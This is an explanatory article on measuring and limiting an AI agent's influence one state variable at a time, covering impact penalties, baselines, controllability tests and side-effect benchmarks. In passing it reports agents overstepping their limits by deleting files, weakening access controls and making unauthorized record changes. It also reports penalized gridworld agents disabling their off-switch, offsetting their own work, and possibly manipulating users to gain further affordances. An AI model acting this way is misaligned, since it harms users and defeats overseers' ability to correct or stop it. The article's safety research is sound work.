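# Measuring an AI Agent's Influence Separately Along Each Dimension of the World State

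## Why measure an agent's influence one dimension at a time?

An AI agent is a program that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, and its influence is the range of changes its actions could cause. An agent with a narrow task, such as tidying a folder of documents, can usually change many things unrelated to that task, so AI safety researchers have looked for ways to measure and limit its influence. The simplest measures give one number for the whole world. Measuring influence separately for each variable in a description of the world lets a designer allow an agent a large influence on one variable and very little on another.

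A world state is a description of the world at one moment, and each variable in it is a state dimension, such as the temperature of a room or one field of a customer's record. An agent's actions change some dimensions and leave others alone. Side dimensions are those that the agent's task does not require it to change. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a side effect is an impact on the environment that the agent's objective does not require. In Krakovna's example, a robot crossing a room breaks a vase that it could have walked around. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) traces side effects to the way people write objectives. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so an agent that optimizes it may cause a major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain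 on the task.

Agents that work on computers now provide examples beyond the vase. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) concerns coding agents that finish a harmless job but delete unrelated files or weaken access controls along the way. It calls this "harmful success". A user who sees the job done has little reason to look for damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a benchmark of 201 tasks that checks both whether the agent reached the goal and whether the user had authorized each change it made. In both cases the damage is to particular entries of the state, such as one file or one permission.

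### Effect, influence and capability

An agent's effect on a dimension is the difference between what happens to that dimension and what would have happened otherwise, which is called the baseline. The baseline is often the course of events in which the agent does nothing. Without a baseline, changes the agent didn't cause, such as nightfall, would count as its effects.

An agent's influence is the change it could make, whether or not it does. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. If the robot spills nothing, it has no effect on the electronics. But its influence over them has still increased, and a designer might well prefer that it had left the bucket outside.

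Several sources make this distinction under other names. The forum post *Learning Impact in RL* and the discussion beneath it contrast "actual impact" with "potential impact", and suggest an agent that learns how to have the largest possible impact so that it can avoid having it. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) separates the control an agent could have from the control it exerts through its present behaviour, and notes that people sometimes conflate the two. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) computes a person's "potential influence" by searching over every policy the person might follow, but cautions that this search scores the situation and does not predict what the person will do. The same caution applies to an AI agent, so a high influence score is not evidence of bad intent.

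The benchmarks above score an agent's effects, so an agent that holds the password to a payroll database but happens to leave the database alone in every test would get a clean result.

Capability is a third concept, which people confuse with influence because both concern what would happen if the system tried. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This account leaves out the system's surroundings. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "affordances" for the resources and opportunities that an environment offers a system, such as internet access or permission to run code. If an operator disconnects a language model from the network, the model can compose an email as well as before, but it has no influence on anybody's inbox.

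Influence therefore depends on both skill and opportunity. In practice, a formula for influence usually assumes perfect skill, so it includes everything the available controls permit, even moves the agent would never discover. If the model of the controls is complete, this assumption overestimates the agent's influence, which is the safer error for a safety limit.

### The exchange of 2017

The idea of limiting influence dimension by dimension goes back to a short exchange on an AI alignment forum. In 2017 David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, posted a thought he described as off-the-cuff. DeepMind had published papers on agents that explore by maximizing their empowerment, the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into a later state. Krueger suggested that an agent that already has a reward to pursue could minimize its empowerment instead, which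 might lead it to avoid intermediate goals that have large effects. Amodei and colleagues had suggested nearly the same penalty a year earlier, with reservations.

Krakovna replied that minimizing empowerment would probably interfere with the agent's task. A useful agent must have large effects on the parts of the world its objective concerns, and it should have no incentive to cancel those effects in strange ways to keep its overall score low. She instead proposed a "sparse empowerment constraint", under which the agent minimizes empowerment over most, but not all, dimensions of the future outcome.

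The comment is three sentences long and contains no formula. It leaves open whether someone names the permitted dimensions in advance or the agent only has to keep their number small. No published paper appears to have developed the proposal in full, although control theory, information theory and the study of learned representations each provide some of the necessary parts.

### A server room, an office and the weather

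Suppose an agent controls the cooling of a server room, and some of the room's heat passes through a wall into an office. The agent cannot affect the outdoor temperature. The world state consists of three temperatures, x1 for the server room, x2 for the office and x3 for the outdoors, each measured in degrees above its usual value.

A vector is a list of numbers in a fixed order, and x(t) stands for the vector (x1, x2, x3) at time step t. The agent's input at that step is u(t). It stands for how far the agent turns the cooling down, on a scale where one unit adds one degree to the server room by the next step; a negative value means extra cooling. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply a vector by a matrix, take one row at a time, multiply each number in the row by the matching number in the vector, and add up the products. Each row yields one entry of a new vector. The whole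 system then fits in one line:

```
x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

     0.5   0    0            1
A =  0.2  0.5   0       B =  0
      0    0   0.9           0
```

Written out row by row, the line becomes three ordinary equations:

```
x1(t+1) = 0.5 x1(t) + u(t)
x2(t+1) = 0.2 x1(t) + 0.5 x2(t)
x3(t+1) = 0.9 x3(t)
```

The server room keeps half of its excess warmth from one step to the next and gains whatever the agent adds. The office keeps half of its own excess and gains 0.2 degrees for each degree of excess in the server room. The outdoor temperature drifts back towards normal by itself. The agent acts directly only on the server room, since B has a single nonzero entry.

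Suppose everything starts at zero and the agent gives one unit of input at the first step and nothing afterwards.

| Step | Server room (x1) | Office (x2) | Outdoors (x3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 |

The office warms up although the agent has no control there, and it does so one step late. For arbitrary inputs, the state after three steps is:

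```
x1(3) = 0.25 u(0) + 0.5 u(1) + u(2)
x2(3) = 0.2 u(0) + 0.2 u(1)
x3(3) = 0
```

These three lines fully describe the agent's influence at a horizon of three steps. A per-dimension measure of influence turns each line into one number.

The example also shows the difference between effect and influence. An agent that leaves the cooling alone has no effect on the office, but it still has influence because the two coefficients of 0.2 remain. An agent that sets u(0) = 1, u(1) = −1 and u(2) = 0 also leaves the office at zero after three steps, though it warms the office by 0.2 degrees in between. If the outdoors had started ten degrees above normal, it would have fallen to 7.29 by the third step with or without the agent, so that change would not be an effect of the agent. Disconnecting the cooling control would make B all zeros and remove the agent's influence on every dimension, but its software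 would be just as capable as before.

Engineers use equations of this form for real buildings. *Uncertainty-Aware Flexibility of Buildings* (Rousseau, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equation plus random noise to predict room temperatures in an occupied residential building, and splits the inputs into heating power, which a controller can set, and weather, which it cannot. The model in *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* (Ngwerume, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tracks the temperatures of the racks, the room air, the liquid coolant and the surrounding mass that stores heat. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) reports that a coarse linear model was enough, after a few hours of learning, for an agent to regulate temperature and airflow on the floor of a working data center.

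The invented system differs from these models in how it handles the weather. Rousseau and colleagues treat the weather as an outside input that warms or cools the rooms, as does *Online Optimization for Controlling HVAC Systems* (2026). The invented system instead includes the outdoor temperature in the state, unconnected to the rooms, so that the state has one dimension the agent cannot change. The short horizon is also practical because, as Rousseau and colleagues note, simple linear models of buildings become less accurate the further ahead they predict.

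### What a single total cannot express

To illustrate Krakovna's objection, suppose a designer caps the agent's total influence over all dimensions. If the cooling job needs an influence of 1.5 on the server room, in whatever unit, the cap must be at least 1.5. But a cap of 1.5 also allows the agent to have an influence of 1.5 on the office and none on the server room, and a higher cap protects the office even less. Telling the agent to minimize the total doesn't solve the problem either, because the largest part of the total is the influence it needs to do its job.

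A designer could repair the first fault by weighting the sum and giving the server room a weight of zero. But this requires measuring influence over each dimension separately and deciding which dimensions to exempt, so the designer would already have the finer measure before adding up the results. The weighted sum would also still let the agent offset a little more influence over the fire alarm with a little less over the lights, whereas separate ceilings on the side dimensions would prevent such trades.

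Counting the affected variables does not work either. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia article on agents that avoid large side effects, points out that every act has some minute influence on everything that follows. Even a twitching thumb does, through its gravity. Every action would therefore get the same maximal count, so the penalty would not favour one over another. Adding up the sizes of the changes avoids this problem but creates bad incentives. An agent that cures cancer while keeping its total impact low might offset the cure by keeping the annual number of deaths unchanged.

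The same kind of fault occurs in ordinary engineering. When Ngwerume and colleagues tuned their model to match only the total cooling power of a supercomputer, the average error in that total was 25.18 kilowatts, close to the 23.52 they got from physical estimates. But the average error in the rack temperature was 15.47 degrees Celsius, compared with 2.03 from the physical estimates. They were only fitting a model, but a safety limit on a total has the same weakness, because the total can look tolerable while one of the underlying quantities is badly off.

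A numerical limit for each dimension lets the designer allow small effects, which a simpler list of forbidden dimensions would not. For example, anyone who adjusts the cooling will warm or chill the office slightly. A limit of zero on the office at every step would prevent the agent from adjusting the cooling in the first two steps, because each of those inputs reaches the office by the third, so the designer needs to set a small positive limit instead.

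The weak point of this approach is that someone still has to choose the dimensions. According to Arbital, which variables matter depends on human values and is hard to specify. Krakovna said on AXRP that a useful impact measure probably cannot be neutral about values, and that preferences could enter through the choice of representation or through weights. Limiting most dimensions by default, as she proposed in 2017, is safer than listing the dangerous ones, because such a list does not cover things the agent only later becomes able to affect. But the default still places no limit on variables left out of the description of the world state.

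### Limits on the world and limits on skill

The 2025 Bounded AI proposal also replaces one limit with many, but its dimensions are an AI system's skills. It aims for systems that are skilled enough in some areas to deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence, but limited enough in others that their combined skills could not cause a catastrophe that nobody can interrupt. For instance, a model for drug research could do without the knowledge of politics and society that would help it persuade people.

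A limit on an agent's skills holds in every deployment, including in parts of the world that no designer thought to list. A limit on a dimension of the world state applies to only one deployment, so someone has to work it out again when the agent moves to a building with thinner walls. But this kind of limit allows a very capable system to do a narrow job, and it can draw distinctions that limits on skills cannot. For example, it can treat the server room and the office differently, even though cooling either one takes the same skill.

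The Bounded AI proposal acknowledges this kind of difficulty. It calls a domain high-risk when the skills that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage, as in medical research and software for life-critical systems. For such domains it also resorts to bounding the system's effects, more tightly outside the domain than within it, and to the operators' ability to interrupt the system.

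Limits on the world have the opposite weakness, because they depend on a model of how the agent can act. The cooling agent might message the office manager to suggest turning up the heating, and no entry in A or B would show it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* raises the possibility that future systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting them further affordances. A ceiling on the office temperature, calculated from the cooling controls alone, would not protect against that, though a low ceiling on persuasive skill would offer some protection.

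## How have earlier impact measures treated separate dimensions?

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) proposes describing the world by millions or billions of variables and penalizing an AI system for disturbing them. Examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The variables are meant to be as varied as possible, so that no system could gain great power without disrupting some of them. Nobody would have to measure them precisely, because the system would only need to estimate how different they would be because of it.

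The system then maximizes

```
U = u − μR
```

where u scores its performance on the task, R is the penalty for impact and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The baseline is the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the system on. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that the "on" signal travels along a wire with a tiny chance of failure. X stands for the signal arriving and ¬X for its failing. If V_w is the complete list of values that the variables take in a possible world w, their first suggestion for the penalty is:

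```
R = max over w of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |
```

In words, R is the largest change that switching the system on makes to the probability of any complete list.

Armstrong and Levinstein's formula compares complete lists of variable values, although their description of the variables as a box that the system has to stay within suggests a separate limit for each variable. Suppose there are 20 variables, each of which is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability when the system is off. Each of the 1,048,576 possible lists then has a probability of just under one in a million. If the system forces the first variable to be 1, half the lists become twice as likely and the other half become impossible. Every probability has changed by just under one in a million, so that is the value of R, even though the system completely controls one variable. Forcing ten of the twenty variables gives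 an R of only about 0.001. A larger μ could compensate, but each unrelated variable that the designer adds to the list again halves the R that results from controlling the first one.

The same paper describes an early way to exempt a permitted dimension. Designers of a system that sends a message can leave the message's content out of the penalty by comparing only worlds in which the system sends the same message. The penalty then blocks other routes of influence, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the message itself can still be very dangerous.

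A later formula comes closer to keeping the variables apart. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, use feature functions, each of which turns a state into one number, such as the office temperature. They compare each feature φ_i in the actual state s with its value in the baseline state s′, and take the largest difference:

```
D = E[ max over i of | φ_i(s) − φ_i(s′) | ]
```

E stands for the expected value, the average over everything that might happen. The maximum is taken over single variables. In the server-room system, one unit of input at the first step leaves the three temperatures at 0.25, 0.2 and 0 after three steps, so D is 0.25. The formula computes a separate difference for each variable but returns only the largest. It also measures effect, not influence. Using the expected value can also make rare disasters look small. For example, a 1 per cent chance of heating the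 office by ten degrees adds only 0.1.

### Measuring lost options

Long lists of variables take a lot of human work. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted a measure that did not depend on features somebody had defined beforehand. They started from reachability, which is how easily the agent can get from one state to another:

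```
reach(x, y) = max over policies of E[ γ^N ]
```

N is the number of steps from x to y, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant states count for less. When γ is 1, the formula gives the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y.

A simple penalty would ask how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. But once the agent has done anything irreversible, that penalty is at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of access over all states:

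```
d_RR(s, s′) = average over all states y of max( reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0 )
```

Krakovna and colleagues compare access to each state separately because an agent can lose access to some states and gain access to others without changing the total. In their example, an agent replaces a dish of sushi with a vase. The agent's empowerment might not change, so a penalty on lost empowerment would miss the destruction of the dish.

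Averaging over states does not separate the variables, because each state combines values of all of them. Suppose a world has a customer record, which is either present or deleted, and a dial with ten positions, giving 20 states. Permanently deleting the record makes ten states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5 (with γ equal to 1). Permanently jamming the dial makes 18 unreachable, for a penalty of 0.9. The dial counts for more only because it has more positions. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, which people could teach the agent through feedback, but a world with only 30 yes-or-no variables has over a billion states to weight.

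Attainable utility preservation uses goals in place of states. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) defines it for an agent with a task reward R and a set of auxiliary rewards, which stand for other goals the agent might have had. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and pursued that goal perfectly afterwards. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

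```
penalty(s, a) = sum over i of | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)
```

The scale is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), so the units of the auxiliary rewards cancel, and λ plays the role of μ. Turner describes the penalty as a distance in a space where each dimension is the attainable value of one auxiliary goal. These dimensions correspond to goals rather than parts of the world, and the formula sums across them.

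The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Turner included gains because staying on makes every goal easier, so an agent penalized only for losses could avoid shutdown without penalty. Of the measures so far, this one is the closest to influence. But it measures how much an action changes the agent's abilities, not how large those abilities are, so an agent that starts with the password to the payroll database isn't penalized for keeping it.

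Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and attainable utility both take the form of a weighted sum of differences in value. Under these definitions, a designer could choose one auxiliary goal for each variable, such as "warm the office", and report each difference separately, but the published penalties add the differences together.

### What a total conceals

Suppose an agent can do its job in two ways. The first warms an office and a medicine fridge by one degree each. The second warms only the fridge, but by 1.8 degrees, which is enough to spoil the medicine.

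| | Office | Fridge | Sum | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second plan | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The second plan, which spoils the medicine, scores better on both the sum and the average, and the first scores better only on the maximum. The average also shrinks as variables that neither plan affects are added to the description of the world. With 98 more of them, the second plan's average falls to 0.018, while its maximum stays at 1.8.

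Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give an example of the same fault in a chemical plant. An AI system chooses between reactions that produce different mixtures of waste, and its penalty depends on the total mass released, so it prefers a reaction that releases a little toxic waste to one that releases a lot of oxygen. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the plant either stops running or keeps releasing toxic waste.

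Taking the maximum would not save the chemical plant either. Ten kilograms of oxygen is a larger number than one kilogram of poison, so the toxic reaction would still look better. The maximum works for the office and the fridge only because a degree matters about equally in both. The repair, which Naiff and Goel do not spell out, is to divide each difference by the amount that the designer is willing to tolerate in that variable. If c_i is the tolerance for variable i, then

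```
max over i of | φ_i(s) − φ_i(s′) | / c_i  ≤  1
```

holds exactly when every variable is within its own tolerance. A maximum with tolerances is thus a set of separate limits written on one line.

This is only true when the maximum serves as a limit. Using it as a penalty to minimize allows unnecessary damage. If the task requires a change of 1.5 in the server room, and that is the largest change, the agent can also change the office by up to 1.5 without raising the penalty. To prevent this, the designer has to exclude the server room from the maximum, which again requires naming the permitted dimension.

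### Compared with what?

All of these formulas need a baseline state s′, and there are three usual choices. One is the agent's starting state. In the server-room system, this baseline would penalize the agent when the outdoor air drifted back to normal on its own. An agent that could change the weather would then have a reason to hold the temperature where it was. Krakovna and colleagues call this kind of behaviour interference. In one of their test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer while the agent walks to a goal. Relative to the starting state, the customer eating the sushi is an irreversible change, so agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the dish off the belt.

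The second baseline is the world in which the agent never acted. The customer eats in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But the agent may now have an incentive to undo its own work, which is called offsetting. In another test world, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Several versions of the penalty led the agent to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

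The third option, called the stepwise inaction baseline, is to compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing it afterwards. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. The cooling agent's input reaches the office one step late, so a comparison at the next step would show no effect on the office, however hot it became. Krakovna et al. and Turner address this by predicting what would follow from each choice if the agent then stopped acting. The measured effect of one unit of input is then 0.2 degrees.

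Even with such predictions, small effects can build up. If the agent gives one unit of input at every step, the office settles at 0.8 degrees above normal, but no single comparison shows more than 0.2. The never-acted baseline would show the full 0.8.

Doing nothing may also be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car is no worse than crashing, so the agent is not penalized for it. The server-room example avoids this problem because an input of zero leaves the cooling at its usual setting. If an input of zero switched the fans off, the baseline would be an overheated room.

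Offsetting is sometimes desirable. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Wind from the open door could knock over a vase, so the agent should close the door after leaving. Under the stepwise baseline, however, the agent receives a penalty for opening the door and no credit for closing it. They distinguish undoing the means to a task, which is desirable, from undoing the task's consequences, which is not. For tasks with a definite goal state, they propose drawing a graph of causes and effects and preventing the agent from interfering with anything downstream of the goal.

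That rule would fail in the server-room example. The office temperature is downstream of the server-room temperature, so the agent would not be free to return the office to normal, even though the people working there would want it to. Treating the dimensions separately is a simpler solution. The designer can exempt the server room and compare the office with the never-acted baseline, because here the designer wants the agent to undo the change. In the rescued-vase example, the vase's condition would also have to be a permitted dimension.

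### Is the world state the wrong thing to measure?

In a 2019 forum post, *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner objected to comparing states at all. Turner argued that researchers should have asked why people find some events a big deal, rather than how different two states of the world are. Turner's answer is that an event matters to people when it changes their ability to get what they want. Losing your keys or your sight changes very little of the physical world, but it can greatly change what you are able to do. A large physical difference can also matter very little. One commenter gave the example of moving a pile of money from the Moon to Alpha Centauri, which is a vast distance but makes no difference to you because you can't spend the money in either place.

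Another commenter replied that such a measure would need a detailed understanding of human values, whereas a comparison of states seems easier to compute. The commenter added that if researchers could teach an AI system human values that well, it was not clear what the theory would add to safety. A third participant thought that small errors would do less harm in such a measure than in an objective the agent maximizes. Turner said that the theory describes human judgments and is not yet a design, and that the most promising design would not need to learn values. Naiff and Goel give some independent support to the idea that impact is easier to learn than values. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland had a large impact, but not on whether it was good.

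Another problem discussed in the thread comes from preserving what people think they can achieve. An agent with this goal might distract a driver who is about to notice a cliff ahead, because noticing it would lower the driver's estimate. Turner accepted that the formulas were not ready to serve as an explicit objective. A limit on the office temperature avoids the driver problem because it doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

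An agent's model of the world does not automatically provide a sensible measure of impact. A further reply claimed that it does, because any useful agent's model already gives displaced air no weight and people a lot. But the model gives weight to whatever affects the agent's own goal, and many side dimensions do not affect it. A robot that only has to cross the room may have no use for the difference between a vase and a cardboard box.

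Krakovna raised a problem with measures that ignore human values, including attainable utility with random auxiliary goals. Most random goals would reward particular arrangements of air molecules, so the measure would mainly track those. An agent that couldn't perceive air molecules would avoid the problem, but it might also fail to perceive poisonous gas. Turner answered that the version meant for the real world defines its goals over the agent's observations rather than the physical state, so the positions of molecules alone would make no difference. AXRP host Daniel Filan described a related puzzle. Almost anything an agent does will change the weather a year later, which should not count as a side effect, but deliberately steering a hurricane into a city should. It is hard to say how the two differ except that people care about one of them.

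The difficulty remains when there are many variables. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI system that tips the Earth very slightly out of balance, which shifts the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by the amount of mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth is trivial by comparison. Taking a maximum over all variables makes this worse, because the change in the orbits would always be the largest. Separate limits would at least prevent the change in the orbits from hiding the deaths, but somebody would still have to decide to include human lives among the variables.

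Turner's objection is therefore strong against physical inventories but weaker against well-chosen variables. Whether the owner can get into the house is also a variable, for example, and losing the keys changes it. Auxiliary goals offer some protection for things that nobody thought to list, but they make it hard for the designer to specify which of the agent's new abilities are acceptable.

### From gridworlds to office software

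The experiments behind these measures used gridworlds, which are small worlds made of squares. Besides the sushi and vase tests, Krakovna and colleagues had an agent push a box out of its way. The short route left the box stuck in a corner, and the longer one left it movable. The simple penalty for being unable to return to the baseline failed with every baseline, because both routes are irreversible, while relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the longer, safer route. For each penalty and each test, the researchers tried eight penalty strengths and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what they really wanted, which a real designer would not have. The tests therefore show that a good strength existed, but not that a designer could have found it without that measure.

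Finding a value of μ that is both safe and useful could be dangerous. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a μ so large that the system does nothing, then lowering it until the system becomes useful. They point out that even after a million harmless reductions, the next one might skip the safe range.

Turner tested attainable utility preservation on five gridworlds with randomly drawn auxiliary rewards, and the full version avoided the side effect in all five. The standard setting used 30 auxiliary rewards, but five were enough. When Turner removed the predictions of delayed effects, or penalized only losses of ability, the agent disabled its off-switch. Relative reachability did worse in its published form, which Turner attributes to its baseline and to its counting only losses. Turner expects it would pass all five tests if both were changed. These results therefore do not show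 whether it is better to measure states or goals.

Later work applied the method to SafeLife, a larger family of simulated worlds, but the older measures remain hard to apply to agents with internet access. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that these measures require observable states, and that nobody can fully observe the open-ended environments where advanced agents operate. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, but still add the scores into one penalty, whose weight they adjust during deployment.

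Much of the recent work on language-model agents tests for side effects instead of penalizing them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied side effects at evaluation time. One such test, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, keeps the dimensions separate because its lists of authorized changes specify individual records and their fields. The checker collects every change the agent made, removes the authorized ones and some routine bookkeeping, and counts whatever remains as damage. For instance, permission to move one meeting does not include permission to cancel the whole series.

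Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both since replaced by newer models), made unauthorized changes in 15.2 per cent of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before changing anything. Without those tasks, the figure for successful runs was 4.1 per cent. The agents made unauthorized changes in about 22 per cent of runs where the target record was part of something larger, such as a series of meetings or an email thread, compared with 9.4 per cent where it stood largely alone.

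This check doesn't need to estimate what would have happened without the agent, because the records in the test change only when the agent changes them. An unauthorized change still counts after the agent reverses it, so offsetting doesn't help the agent. But the list doesn't include the size of each change, so moving the wrong meeting by a minute counts the same as moving it by a month. That works for database fields but would not work for the temperature of an office that always warms up a little.

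## Which dimensions can the agent move, and how much effort does each take?

Most of the measures so far score what an agent did, or how a single action changed its options. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, starts instead from what the inputs could do. Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman published a test for controllability, meaning that some sequence of inputs can bring a system to any chosen state. Versions of the test for single variables show which dimensions an agent can move, and a related matrix gives the effort each one takes.

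### Kalman's test

If the server-room system starts at zero, its state after three steps is

```
x(3) = B u(2) + AB u(1) + A²B u(0)
```

The vector B is the change that one unit of input makes one step later, AB is the change after two steps, and A²B the change after three:

```
       1            0.5             0.25
B  =   0      AB =  0.2      A²B =  0.2
       0            0               0
```

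Every effect the agent can have is a mixture of these three vectors. Kalman's test is to put them side by side in a matrix and find its rank, the number of independent directions in which its columns point. A system with n variables is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, ..., Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. Here n is three but the rank is two. The agent can bring the server room and the office to any pair of temperatures, but no mixture of the vectors changes the outdoor temperature.

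By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, every higher power of A is a linear combination of the powers below n, so A³B and all later vectors add no new direction, and more time would not let the agent reach more states. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) uses this theorem in its proof.

*Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) gives an equivalent condition: a system is uncontrollable when some left eigenvector of A is orthogonal to B. This means that some weighted sum of the variables evolves by itself, and no input affects it. In the example, that sum is the outdoor temperature, which shrinks by a tenth at each step whatever the agent does.

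The designer of a limited agent wants the side dimensions to be uncontrollable, whereas engineers usually regard an uncontrollable variable as a defect because they want to control the whole machine.

### A test for chosen variables

Kalman's test returns a single verdict of "not controllable" for the whole system, which does not help a designer who is worried about the office. The version for chosen variables uses a second matrix, C, that picks them out of the state. The chosen variables are then y = Cx, and the system is output controllable if some input can bring y to any chosen value. The condition looks almost the same as before:

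```
rank [CB, CAB, ..., CAⁿ⁻¹B] = number of chosen variables
```

*Optimal trajectory tracking* (2016) traces this condition to Kalman's papers of 1959 and 1960. Network researchers study the same problem as target control.

For a single variable, the matrix shrinks to one row of numbers, and the agent can move the variable if any of them is not zero. The server room's row is 1, 0.5, 0.25 and the office's is 0, 0.2, 0.2, so the agent can move both. It cannot move the outdoor variable, whose row is all zeros.

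Testing variables one at a time can overstate what the agent can do to them together. Suppose a second office shares an identical wall with the server room. Its row is also 0, 0.2, 0.2, so it passes by itself, but the two offices fail when tested as a pair because they always have the same temperature. This is harmless when setting a limit on each dimension, since the designer wants to know whether the agent can change an office's temperature at all.

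### Why yes or no is too coarse

Suppose the server room's exhaust warms the outdoor air by a millionth of a degree for each degree of excess heat. The zero in the bottom left corner of A becomes 0.000001, and the three vectors are now linearly independent. According to Kalman's test, the agent can then bring the outdoor temperature to any value.

In a detailed enough model, every action affects every variable, so the agent passes a yes-or-no test of influence on all of them. According to *On Quantitatively Measuring Controllability of Complex Networks* (2016), a linear system whose entries can take any value is controllable with probability one, and an arbitrarily small disturbance makes an uncontrollable system controllable. *On Almost Controllability of Dynamical Complex Networks with Noises* (2017) proves that this holds even with only one input. Arbital gives an informal example, a twitching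 thumb whose gravity disturbs everything.

The result assumes that no entry has to be zero. Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros (2014), in *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks*, note that if the zeros stay fixed, the rank is the same for almost all values of the other entries. The outdoors is therefore beyond the agent's influence only if the zero represents a link that is truly absent. This is rarely true in a physical model, where a zero usually means that the modeller thought a link too weak to include. Software comes closer to a true zero, because a program without permission to write to a table can't influence it unless it finds a security flaw or gets a person to do the writing.

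One remedy is to measure how close a system is to being uncontrollable, which Paige suggested in 1981, according to *Numerical Optimization of Eigenvalues of Hermitian Matrix Functions* (2011). This distance is the size of the smallest change to A and B that makes the system fail Kalman's test. With the leaky exhaust, it is at most a millionth, because deleting the new entry makes the system fail. A distance this small shows that control over something is very weak, but it is one number for the whole system, so it does not identify the outdoors as the weak point.

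### Effort, one dimension at a time

A finer measure is the effort a change takes. Control engineers measure effort as the sum of the squared inputs and call it energy, although it need not match any physical energy. In the office example, the temperature after three steps is 0.2 u(0) + 0.2 u(1).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a weighted sum of inputs can't exceed the square root of the sum of the squared weights times the square root of the energy. The two squared weights are 0.04 each, so they add up to 0.08. With one unit of energy, the agent can therefore move the office by at most √0.08, or about 0.28 degrees, by splitting the energy equally between the first two steps.

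The controllability Gramian collects these sums for all variables at once. Roy and Xue (2019), in *Controllability-Gramian Submatrices for a Network Consensus Model*, write it for systems that move in steps; in continuous time an integral replaces the sum. For three steps,

```
W = B Bᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ + (A²B)(A²B)ᵀ

       1.3125   0.15   0
W  =   0.15     0.08   0
       0        0      0
```

The superscript T turns a column into a row, so each term is a table of products. The entry Wii on the diagonal is the sum of squared weights for variable i, and each off-diagonal entry records how far the same inputs move two variables together. Two formulas turn the diagonal into a measure of influence:

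```
largest change in variable i with energy E   =  √(Wii × E)
least energy needed to change it by d        =  d² / Wii
```

One unit of energy moves the server room by at most 1.15 degrees, the office by 0.28 and the outdoors not at all. With the leaky exhaust, W33 is about three trillionths instead of zero. The agent can then shift the outdoor temperature by less than two millionths of a degree with one unit of energy, and a full degree would take more than 300 billion units. Kalman's test put the outdoors in the same class as the office, but by this measure the outdoor temperature, unlike the office's, is practically out of the agent's reach.

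The cost also depends on what the agent has to do with the other variables. These are the cheapest ways to make four different changes by the third step:

| Goal at step 3 | u(0), u(1), u(2) | Energy | Side result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office up 1, server room free | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 12.5 | Server room up 1.88 |
| Office up 1, server room at 0 | 2.73, 2.27, −1.82 | 15.9 | None |
| Server room up 1, office free | 0.19, 0.38, 0.76 | 0.76 | Office up 0.11 |
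| Server room up 1, office at 0 | −0.12, 0.12, 0.97 | 0.97 | None |

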